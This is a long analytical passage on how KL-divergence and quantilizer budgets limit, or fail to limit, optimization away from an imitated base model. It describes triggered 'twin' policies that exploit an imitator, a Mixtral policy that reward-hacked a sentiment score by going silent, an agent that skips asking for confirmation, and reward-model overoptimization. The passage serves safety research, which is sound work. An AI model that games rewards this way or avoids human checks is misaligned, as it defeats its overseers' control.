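1. Write a program that searches for a policy whose expected score on the goal is above some target. The target can be anything below the best achievable score.
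2. For each candidate model of the person, construct a twin. The twin makes the same predictions as the original until the trigger happens, and from then on it predicts that the person will follow the policy from step 1. Its program is longer than the original by at most Δ bits, which is enough to describe the goal, the trigger and the target and to add the search.
3. The twin's prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
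4. Since the trigger has never happened, the twin and the original have made identical predictions about everything so far. The data have multiplied both weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them hasn't changed.
5. Every candidate has a twin, so the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. Once the trigger happens, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it.

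The policy's density ratio relative to the imitator is then never above 2^Δ, which gives

KL(Q‖P) ≤ Δ = K(goal) + K(trigger) + K(target) + d bits

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes something. The constant d covers the fixed code for the search and the "if" statements. The paper states the bound with a division by log 2, but its proof gives Δ bits. K(target) stands for the complexity of the product of the target and the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. A slight adjustment to the target can often make this product a simple number.

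Step 5 limits every density ratio, so the max-divergence is also at most Δ. A quantilizer with a budget of Δ bits from the same imitator would therefore score at least as high as this policy. The stricter divergences from the earlier sections don't help, because the problem is in P.

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound, so more data can help only by making the trigger more complicated, as simple events stop being new. But "it is now step number N" describes an event that first happens at step N, and some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues use such events to prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An optimizer can copy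 the imitator exactly until one of these events occurs, using none of its budget, and then use all of it at once.

The theorem shows only that a high-scoring policy is reachable. The conclusion that such a policy is harmful depends on a further assumption, that scoring nearly as high as possible on an imperfect goal is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure the maximum reward forever by taking control of the system that issues its rewards. "Maximize total reward" is a very short description, so K(goal) is small.

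Nobody has calculated Δ for a realistic case. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but even a program of 100 characters takes 800 bits before compression. If Δ is in the hundreds, the theorem has no bearing on a budget of 10 bits for a system's whole lifetime. The problem it describes is much more serious for larger budgets, such as those that build up over many choices.

Solomonoff induction is also impossible to run, since it would have to consider every possible program. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that if such reasoning fails here, we should worry about systems that come closer to it. They also cite AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's suggestion that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. But a trained network is one fitted function, with no explicit list of candidates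 and twins, so it might give the twins' behaviour far less or far more than 2^−Δ of its probability.

### The silent teacher

To see whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of the language model Mixtral 8x7B, which only predicts text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and a policy that started from Mixtral wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the policy received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, rated the reply. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

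They first tried the usual fixed per-token KL penalty. Once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and with a stronger penalty the policy never learned anything. So they built the limit into the policy's architecture. At each token, the policy chose what fraction of its remaining budget to use, and the software mixed its output with Mixtral's to match that amount. The total budget for a conversation was 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits). They trained three policies with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

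The policies with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and after a few empty lines from the teacher, continued silence from both adds hardly any divergence. The policies also switched from double to single spacing, which fits more replies into 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small to make that switch or guarantee empty replies, but the policy used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

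In both cases, most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Doubling the length of the conversations without raising the total budget halved the average divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimized teacher.

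| Pair | Less optimized teacher was better | Less optimized teacher was more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral and 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

These results show that a KL budget of 10 nats allows bad behaviour, as the earlier bounds implied, but they don't show that the imitation causes it. The same budget measured from real conversations would also allow any behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 22,000 of them, since e^10 is about 22,026.

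Cohen and colleagues make a separate argument about the distance from real conversations. They find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If the rate is lower than that, a policy that always does this is more than 10 nats from real conversations, though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral. The rate probably is lower, but nobody has counted. The 1 in 22,000 threshold also applies only to a policy that is always silent, and the 10-nat policies were not. If a policy were silent in half its conversations, silence alone would put it more than 10 nats from the real data only if fewer than about 1 in 2 billion real conversations were like that.

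The step in the proof where the near-optimal policy is easy to describe because the goal is easy to describe remains untested. Silence probably earns close to the highest reward in this experiment, but it is simple for unrelated reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim support only for the rest of the argument, that an imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviour that the people it imitates would not show, and that an optimizer can exploit that probability.

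### A pessimistic imitator

To fix this, they propose replacing the base distribution with the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed it for environments that never restart, where one mistake can change everything that follows.

This imitator ranks the candidates by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives it. When the candidates disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the leftover probability to ask the person what to do.

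| Action | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save on supplies | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Save on staff | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Delay scans | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask the planner | | | 0.20 |

Call this imitator's distribution P_min. If the planner's true distribution T is among the remaining candidates, P_min(x) can't exceed T(x) for any x. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

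KL(Q‖P_min) ≥ KL(Q‖T)

Every policy within a given budget of P_min is therefore within the same budget of the planner. Cohen and colleagues prove this for KL divergence, and the same reasoning works for max-divergence. The twins now do no harm, because adding a candidate to the set can only lower the minimum. A policy with a finite KL divergence from P_min will never do anything the planner would never do.

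The theorem depends on T staying in the set. If T has prior weight w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For that probability to be close to 1, α has to be much smaller than w. Nobody knows w, and a smaller α keeps more candidates in the set, which leads to more questions.

The remedy makes the planner's own harm rate the right one to use, but it doesn't make KL budgets stronger. If 1 in 10,000 of her plans is harmful, a 10-bit KL budget still allows the chance of harm to reach 0.81.

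Using P_min as the base also limits the optimizer's freedom to act. In the example above, the candidates agree on only 80% of the probability, so any policy that always chooses an action itself has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats from P_min. In the worst case, P_min gives every action a probability of 0, and every policy that acts has infinite divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues would let the optimizer ask the person instead of acting.

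Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator's questions become rare, because the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, is finite even over infinite time. In their toy model, a travel agent picks restaurants for three demanding clients. The imitator has about half a million candidate models of the agent's taste, and a client quits once the recommendations clearly come from the wrong distribution. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which involved a request, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client ever quit.

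The theoretical bounds are much looser than the toy result. The limit on the sum of cubes is the number of actions times α^−3 · (24/w + 12). In the toy model α is 10^−14, and if the candidates start with equal weights, the limit is about 2 × 10^50. The paper also bounds how likely the imitator is to cause an event that the person would rarely cause. With these values, that bound is vacuous unless the event's probability under the person is below about e^(−6×10^16). These two theorems describe long-run behavior, but they don't help decide how many people to have on call. The containment theorem doesn't depend on them.

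Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the remedy on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently. It would have to track the weights of every plausible model of the people who wrote the training data, while a language model like Mixtral is a single network trained to predict text. An ensemble of separately trained networks is the obvious substitute, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. If ten networks all give a silent teacher a probability of 1 in 22,000, the minimum of their probabilities is also 1 in 22,000. The theory also requires T itself to be one of the candidate models, and a real person's behaviour will never exactly match any of them.

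### Replies and partial substitutes

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Their position fits the theorem, because if the twins hold 2^−Δ of the weight, sampling from the imitator will almost never produce their behaviour. The danger comes from an optimizer that can multiply that behaviour's probability by 2^Δ.

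Some LessWrong commenters objected that Cohen and colleagues' plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what the demonstrator couldn't. One pointed out that people can judge results better than methods, and would reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps towards it looked strange. Another doubted that imitation is fundamentally more limited than reward, since both have to extrapolate to new situations. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the objection, and expect their approach to allow performance that is "decently-superhuman" but well short of the best possible.

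Another reply compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. It suggested limiting the divergence at several scales, such as single tokens and a summary of the whole conversation. The data-processing inequality implies that a summary can't have a higher divergence than the full text, so this would help only if the summary had a tighter limit than the full text. If Mixtral's teacher is silent 1 time in 22,000, a limit of 1 nat on the summary "the teacher is silent" would keep silence to about 15% of conversations, but someone would have to think of that summary in advance.

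Others apply pessimism to the reward instead of the imitator. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace a single reward for each answer with a distribution of possible rewards r. The pessimistic reward is then

−τ · ln E[e^(−r/τ)]

where τ is the weight on the KL penalty. If three reward models score an answer 1, 1 and −2, and τ is 1, the pessimistic reward is about −1.0. A very large τ gives the average, 0, and a τ near 0 gives the lowest score, −2. This should help when the reward models disagree, but it wouldn't have stopped the silent teacher if every sentiment model had scored an empty reply as neutral.

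Keeping a model close to its reference early in training can even increase reward hacking later. Developers often train a model on a fixed dataset first, limiting how far it may move from the reference, and then continue with live feedback. *Pessimism's Paradox*, a 2026 paper that used three small reward models as its reward, found that a stricter limit in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second. It attributes this to outputs unlike those in the training data.

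Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling, the procedure from the last section that returns nothing after R rejections, is the closest thing to a pessimistic imitator that anyone has run. It accepts a candidate with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all of them. With s = 1, the probability of each accepted output is proportional to the lowest probability any model gives it.

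A small test of consensus sampling used three sources of images, one of which hid a made-up credit card number in every image. Across 30 prompts, it never returned an image with a hidden number. With one try, it returned nothing for 37% of the prompts, and with four, it always returned an image. The test was easy because the bad source gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to all others.

Language models may overlap very little on long texts, in which case the method usually returns nothing. Suppose two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 20%. After R tries, the chance of returning nothing is at most 0.9^R, so 29 tries bring it below 5%. But the bound on risk grows in proportion to R, so 29 tries count as log₂ 29 ≈ 4.9 bits of selection.

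*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the procedure so that it returns an output more often. In one version, after R rejections it tosses a coin and, on heads, returns a rejected candidate anyway. This gives up the original bound. If two safe models never produce some harmful output and the third always does, this version with R = 1 returns that output 1 time in 6, while consensus sampling never would.

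Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions and tries to maximize its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that can be learned when mistakes are harmless, there is an algorithm whose rate of asking falls towards zero and whose performance approaches the best possible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

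## Budgets spent over many choices

An AI system that runs a hospital's purchasing makes thousands of choices, as does a language model that writes a long answer one token at a time. A limit that looks strict for one choice can be very loose for the whole series.

### The chain rule for KL divergence

Let x₁, …, x_T be the choices in order. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The density ratio of the sequence is therefore the product of the ratios at each step, and its logarithm is a sum. Averaging that sum over sequences from Q gives the chain rule:

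KL(Q‖P) = Σ_t E_Q[ KL( Q(x_t | history) ‖ P(x_t | history) ) ]

The total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, where the expectation is over the histories that Q produces. Any replies from the outside world add nothing to the total, because a given history leads to the same distribution of replies whether the choices came from P or Q.

Suppose an AI agent works through a task of 1,000 steps. Under the base distribution P, it stops to ask a person for confirmation with probability 0.995% at each step and otherwise carries on. Under the optimized distribution Q, it never asks. The divergence of Q from P is −ln(0.99005) = 0.01 nats per step, or 10 nats over the task. Under P, the agent would get through all 1,000 steps without asking in only about one in 22,000 tasks.

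In the running example, every bound is vacuous above 13.3 bits, or 9.21 nats. If each plan is the result of 1,000 choices, a divergence of 0.01 nats per choice adds up to 10 nats, which exceeds that limit. A max-divergence budget of 10 bits, split equally among the choices, would let each action become at most 0.7% more likely than under P.

The chain rule allows unequal shares. A policy can follow P exactly for 999 steps and use all 10 nats on the last one, or use most of them at the start, as the silent teacher did.

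### Rényi budgets

The Rényi divergence of order above 1 has no such simple sum, but it does have an upper bound. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues needed one for *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018), which uses recordings of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. The estimate gets less reliable as the order-2 divergence between the two policies' trajectories grows, where a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions. They prove that for a task of H steps,

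D_α(Q‖P) ≤ H · max_s D_α( Q(·|s) ‖ P(·|s) )

where s is a state. The proof works backwards from the last step. The average of the density ratio to the power α is a product over steps, and averaging over the last action multiplies it by at most the value in the worst state. Taking out that factor leaves the same problem with H − 1 steps. (The paper equates this average with e^D, which is right only at order 2. The same steps work with e^((α−1)·D), and the result is the same.)

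Metelli and colleagues call the bound "extremely conservative". It treats every step as if it had the divergence of the worst state, even if the policy rarely reaches that state. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 nats in every state except an emergency, where it is 5 nats, and an emergency happens at most once per task. For 1,000 steps, the bound is 5,000 nats. The same proof works if we instead use the largest total divergence along any possible path, which here is just under 15 nats.

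They replace the bound with an estimate that uses only visited states. They multiply the values of e^D across the states in each recorded trajectory, then average these products over the trajectories. This is much less conservative, but it isn't a bound. The trajectories come from the old policy, so they will probably miss a state that the old policy almost never reached, even if the new policy reaches it every time. In some of their experiments, each round had 100 trajectories, which would rarely include a state that the old policy reaches in one trajectory out of 100,000.

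### What composition theorems save

In differential privacy, losses accumulate in the same way when an organisation answers many questions about one dataset. Composition theorems show that the total privacy loss is often far below the sum of the worst-case losses for each answer.

Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, each step keeps the probability of every action within a factor of e^ε of its base probability in both directions. In the worst case, the logarithm of the density ratio reaches T·ε after T steps. Reaching it would require every step to produce an action that Q has made as much more likely as the limit allows. In fact Q sometimes produces actions that it has made less likely, and these reduce the total. The logarithm averages at most ε²/2 per step under Q, and random variation around that average grows only with the square root of T. With probability at least 1 − δ, the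 total is therefore at most

T · ε²/2 + ε · √(2T · ln(1/δ))

With 1,000 steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 1 in 100,000, the limit is 0.05 + 1.52 = 1.57 nats instead of 10. In the running example, the chance of harm is then at most e^1.57 · h + δ, or about 0.0005, while there is no guarantee with a limit of 10 nats.

The saving depends on the limit holding in both directions. This is natural in differential privacy, where neither dataset is the reference, but selection usually violates the limit in one direction. The agent that never asks for confirmation makes carrying on only 1% more likely, but it reduces the probability of asking to zero. Because it never asks, nothing offsets the small increases, and they add up to the full 10 nats. Repeated quantilizing has the same problem, since every sequence of T actions that a quantilizer can produce is exactly (1/s)^T times as likely as under P.

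The steps also have to be small. For 100 steps with ε = 1, the formula gives 98 nats instead of 100.

### Limiting each action or the whole policy

A blood bank starts with 100 units in stock. Each day, the base policy orders one unit more or one unit fewer than the hospital uses, with equal probability. The chance of running out within 1,000 days is about 1 in 640. A policy optimized to save money places the smaller order on 55% of days. It diverges from the base policy by 0.005 nats per day, and no single order would look odd to someone checking it. But the stock falls by an average of 0.1 units a day, and the chance of running out within 1,000 days rises to about 56%.

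A quantilizer with s = 0.1 can choose among complete 1,000-day sequences of orders or choose each day's order separately. In the first case, the chance of running out of blood is at most ten times the base rate, or 1.6%. In the second, it picks the smaller order every day, because that order makes up the cheapest tenth of the options, and the blood runs out on day 100.

A quantilizer's bound on harm applies to whatever it draws, so a bound for whole policies includes all the harm that builds up over a sequence of actions, while a bound for single actions covers only the harm that each action does by itself. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

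Quantilizing the whole sequence doesn't necessarily lower the score. Suppose a hospital has two scanners and decides what fraction of each one's maintenance to skip. Under P, the two fractions are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the score is their sum. Patients suffer only if both fractions exceed 0.9, which happens 1% of the time under P.

| Method | Average score | Chance of harm |
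|---|---|---|
| Quantilize each scanner, s = 0.1 | 1.900 | 100% |
| Quantilize the pair, s = 0.1 | 1.702 | 10% |
| Quantilize the pair, s = 0.01 | 1.906 | up to 100% |

Quantilizing the two choices separately gives the pair a budget of 1/100, regardless of what the designer intended. A designer who accepts that budget can get a slightly higher score by quantilizing the pair directly.

Separate limits are enough if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision and no decision affects the circumstances of a later one. Each term is then at most 1/s times its base value, so the sum is too. The blood bank doesn't meet the second condition, because each order changes the next day's stock. If the total harm is still a sum of daily harms that each depend only on that day's state and action, it is enough to limit how much more often the policy reaches each state-action pair than P does.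 Laidlaw and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their occupancy penalty.

Limits on single actions do give some guarantee about the states a policy will reach, but it weakens quickly with time. Yang, Ji and colleagues, in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), divide the difference in total reward or cost between two policies into two parts. One comes from choosing different actions in the states that the old policy visits, and the other from visiting different states. In the simplest case of their bound, the second part is at most

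γ/(1 − γ)² · ε · (average of 2·TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in a state. The discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and ε is the largest average error that a one-step prediction of future reward makes in any state. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears twice because the actions can differ at about that many steps, and each difference can affect about that many later steps.

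For the blood bank, TV is 0.05 and γ is 0.999, so the bound is about 99,900 · ε. If a day's cost is between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 1,000, so the bound is vacuous unless ε is below about 0.01. Making the daily shift ten times smaller would tighten the bound only tenfold, while extending the horizon from 1,000 days to 10,000 would loosen it about a hundredfold.

Another way to limit the whole policy is to make a single random choice at the start. Metelli and colleagues tested a version of their method that draws the policy's parameters at random before each episode and then acts without further randomness. The divergence no longer depends on the number of steps, but it grows with the number of parameters. If the parameters follow independent normal distributions, shifting each mean by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.01 nats per parameter to the order-2 divergence,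 or 10 nats again with 1,000 parameters. For neural networks, they found that the penalty was so sensitive to small changes that learning became too cautious. They then grouped the parameters by neuron and penalized each group separately, which worked better but no longer limited the total divergence.

### What an average over prompts hides

Developers usually report the KL divergence of a language model as an average over prompts. The chain rule applies again here, with the prompt as the first step. Prompts have the same distribution under P and Q, so they contribute no divergence, and the divergence over pairs of prompt and answer is the average divergence per prompt.

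An average of 0.01 nats per prompt could come from 0.01 nats on every prompt, or from 10 nats on 1 prompt in 1,000 and none on the rest. On that one prompt, the model could always give an answer that P gives once in 22,000 times. In the running example, every plan written for that prompt could be harmful.

The average does limit harm over all prompts together. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and an average of 0.01 nats, at most 0.38% of all plans can be harmful. That gives little protection to the people who send the affected prompt, who might all be asking about the same rare disease. This limit also holds only for the mix of prompts that the developers used. If the affected prompt makes up 1 in 10 of the prompts after release, the average rises to 1 nat without any change to the model, and for a user who sends only that prompt, it is 10 nats.

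Higher-order divergences are more sensitive to a large divergence on a rare prompt. If the divergence on the affected prompt is 10 nats at every order, the order-2 divergence over all prompts is ln(0.999 + 0.001 · e^10) = 3.14 nats, compared with 0.01 for KL. The max-divergence is 10 nats, because it is the largest divergence on any prompt, however rare.

### Many copies of one system

Expected harms add up over copies, whether or not the copies behave independently. If hospitals use the plan generator a million times a year, plans drawn from P would include 100 harmful ones on average. With a max-divergence budget of 10 bits for each plan, the expected number of harmful plans is at most 102,400.

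The same expected number of harmed hospitals can come with very different risks. If 1,000 hospitals each use one plan and each has a 10.24% chance of a harmful one, about 102 will be harmed on average. With independent draws, the number will nearly always be between 70 and 135. If every hospital receives the same plan, there is a 10.24% chance that all 1,000 are harmed on the same day. The shared plan is worse because when only some hospitals delay urgent scans, the others can take their patients.

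Copies can act together without sharing a random draw if they use the same score, like the 20 quantilizing traders in the market-crash example. Harms that require many copies often consist of actions that are harmless individually and so aren't rare under P. Suppose 200 hospitals buy a drug, and under P each independently chooses the cheapest supplier 10% of the time. There is a shortage if 100 or more order from that supplier. Under P, about 20 order from it, and the chance of a shortage is less than 1 in 10^44. If each hospital instead uses a quantilizer with s = 0.1 that ranks suppliers by price, all 200 choose the cheapest, and the shortage is certain.

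Each quantilizer again keeps within its own bound, but that bound assumes that the other hospitals go on behaving as they did under P.

A quantilizer that chose all 200 orders together with a budget of 10 bits would keep the chance of a shortage below 1 in 10^40. It would also save much less money, because only about 35 hospitals would use the cheapest supplier. If the hospitals chose separately and split the 10 bits equally, each would have 0.05 bits and could raise its chance of choosing that supplier from 10% to about 10.4%.

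## Whether divergence predicts harm in experiments

The earlier bounds limit harm if the assumed base rate of harm is correct and the process stays within its budget. People who train models often rely on a stronger claim. They plot quality against KL divergence and hope to estimate from the divergence how much quality a model has lost. No theorem supports this, because a limit on harm is not an estimate of it. In the running example, a process with a KL divergence of 10 bits from the accepted plans may produce a harmful plan 81% of the time, or never. Divergence predicts harm only if real processes with the same divergence cause similar amounts of harm, and only experiments can show whether they do.

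### A large reward model in place of people

Most of these experiments copy a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgment. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of its choices.

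They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score. They rescaled the scores so that the starting model averaged 0 and the gold scores had a variance of 1. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, in nats. With a perfect proxy and normally distributed scores, the best achievable gain is proportional to d, as the section on divergence showed. The curves that fitted the gold score bend away from that straight line:

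| Method | Average gold score | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score back at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d · (a − b·d) | (a/2b)² | at 4 times the peak's KL |
| Reinforcement learning | d · (a − b·ln d) | e^(2a/b − 2) | at 7.4 times the peak's KL |

The values of a and b depend on the method. Roughly, a is the early gain per unit of d, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain as d grows. If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 4 nats, or about 147 draws, one standard deviation above its starting value, and falls back to that value at 16 nats.

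Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then tried up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and the curve predicted the new results well. So KL divergence predicted average quality for one method and one proxy.

Neither curve can hold at every d. If gold scores under the starting model follow a bell curve, the sub-Gaussian bound keeps their average between −√2·d and √2·d. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, so it exceeds the upper limit near there, and Gao and colleagues say it probably fails there. The best-of-n curve eventually drops below the lower limit, but with the values above this happens only beyond 93 nats, which would take about e^94 draws. At 4 nats the bound allows any average between −2.8 and 2.8, and the best-of-n curve gives 1.

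Larger proxies lost quality more slowly. As the number of parameters rose, *b* fell smoothly for both methods, and *a* hardly changed for reinforcement learning. More training data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, training four times on the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, and training once on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

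The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would only slow the improvement in quality, as in Kwa and colleagues' light-tailed case. They therefore attribute most of the fall in quality to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

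### The same KL divergence from different methods

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. It also reached a higher KL divergence before quality began to fall. A budget of 6 nats that takes best-of-n past its peak may barely affect a model trained by reinforcement learning.

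Divergence can be a poor predictor of harm, partly because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward. Suppose the starting model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the trained model always writes "Sure". This adds 1 bit of KL divergence without affecting quality, and a hundred such habits in a long answer would add 100 bits. A small, targeted change can also greatly increase harm while adding little divergence. In the running example, 0.05 bits are enough to raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

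The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Even then, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores and peaked at a higher gold score.

Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty in only one set of their reinforcement learning runs. Varying the penalty in that set did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the model stop diverging sooner, which affected the gold score much as ending training early would. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, so it widened the gap between the score the developer sees and the gold score, which is the one that matters. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be very sensitive to the training settings.

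Collecting fresh preference data along the way should also change what a given divergence costs. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers retrain the proxy k times at equal steps of d, the gold score becomes

d · (a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

The peak then moves to k times the original d, so the KL divergence at the peak is k² times as large. Ten rounds would allow 100 times as much divergence before quality fell. This result was derived but not tested. It assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add across rounds. It can't hold for very large k, because the fitted curve fails at small d.

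Even the gain in the proxy score doesn't depend on KL(Q‖P) alone. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that exponential tilting with strength β raises the average score by exactly

( KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q) ) / β

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. For bell-curve scores this reduces to the earlier square-root rule, but for other distributions the two terms can differ and the rule is only approximate. The paper also proves that, if the proxy's errors average to zero, the gap between optimizing the proxy and optimizing the gold reward depends on β and the proxy's mean squared error.

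### Average quality and rare harm

All these curves are averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, the number of draws can be a poor guide to quality. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.55. Over the same range, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.95.

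An average can also hide the kind of harm in the running example. Suppose selection raises the share of harmful plans from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and each harmful plan has a gold score 3 standard deviations below the rest. The average falls by only 0.03 standard deviations. If the other plans improve by more than that, the gold curve still rises even though harmful plans have become a hundred times more common. The gold model might not score harmful plans lower at all, since it is a reward model too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that their setup leaves out any gap between what the labels reward and what people want.

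These experiments test whether divergence predicts a loss of average quality, which is related to the harm c in the earlier bounds but not the same.

### Training directly on preferences

Many developers now skip the reward model and use methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO). Training on a reward with a KL penalty would ideally produce an exponential tilt, in which the log of the density ratio is proportional to the reward, plus a constant. The model's density ratios can therefore serve as the reward. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers so that the ratio rises more for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

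Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, repeated the measurements for DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They replaced the gold score with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

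The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models with loose constraints did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as they moved further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula is right.

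The height and position of the hump varied with model size and training method. The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences under the same constraints and began to decline almost at once, while the largest was less prone to decline. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found for policy size, perhaps because in DPO a larger model also supplies a better implicit reward. IPO stayed closer to the starting model than the other two methods and declined less. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model did better at some divergences and worse at low ones, and it still declined.

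They attribute part of the decline to gaps in the data. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the preference data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss depends only on the relative probability of the first two, so a model that gives each of them half the time fits the data no better than one that almost always gives the third, which nobody has rated, and gives the other two equally rarely. In a small artificial environment, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

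The usual training statistics didn't show this. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the accuracy at ranking pairs of answers were at most weakly related to the quality of the model's summaries.

### One turning point or several

If the gold score has a single peak, it is enough to find that peak and stop there. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a related theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods and any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as selection increases or changes direction exactly once. They distinguish four cases: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise, which they call "reward grokking".

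The theorem is false as stated. Let t be the share of P that has a lower proxy score than a given output. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs with t between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.95 and 0.99, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| Draws | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.007 |

The average falls, rises and falls again. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with the number of draws.

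A narrower claim is true, and it covers the most natural case. Suppose the true reward r(t) rises up to some point t₀ and falls after it. The average under best-of-n is the integral of r(t) · n·t^(n−1), and integrating by parts and then differentiating with respect to n gives its slope:

slope = ∫ r′(t) · (−ln t) · tⁿ dt

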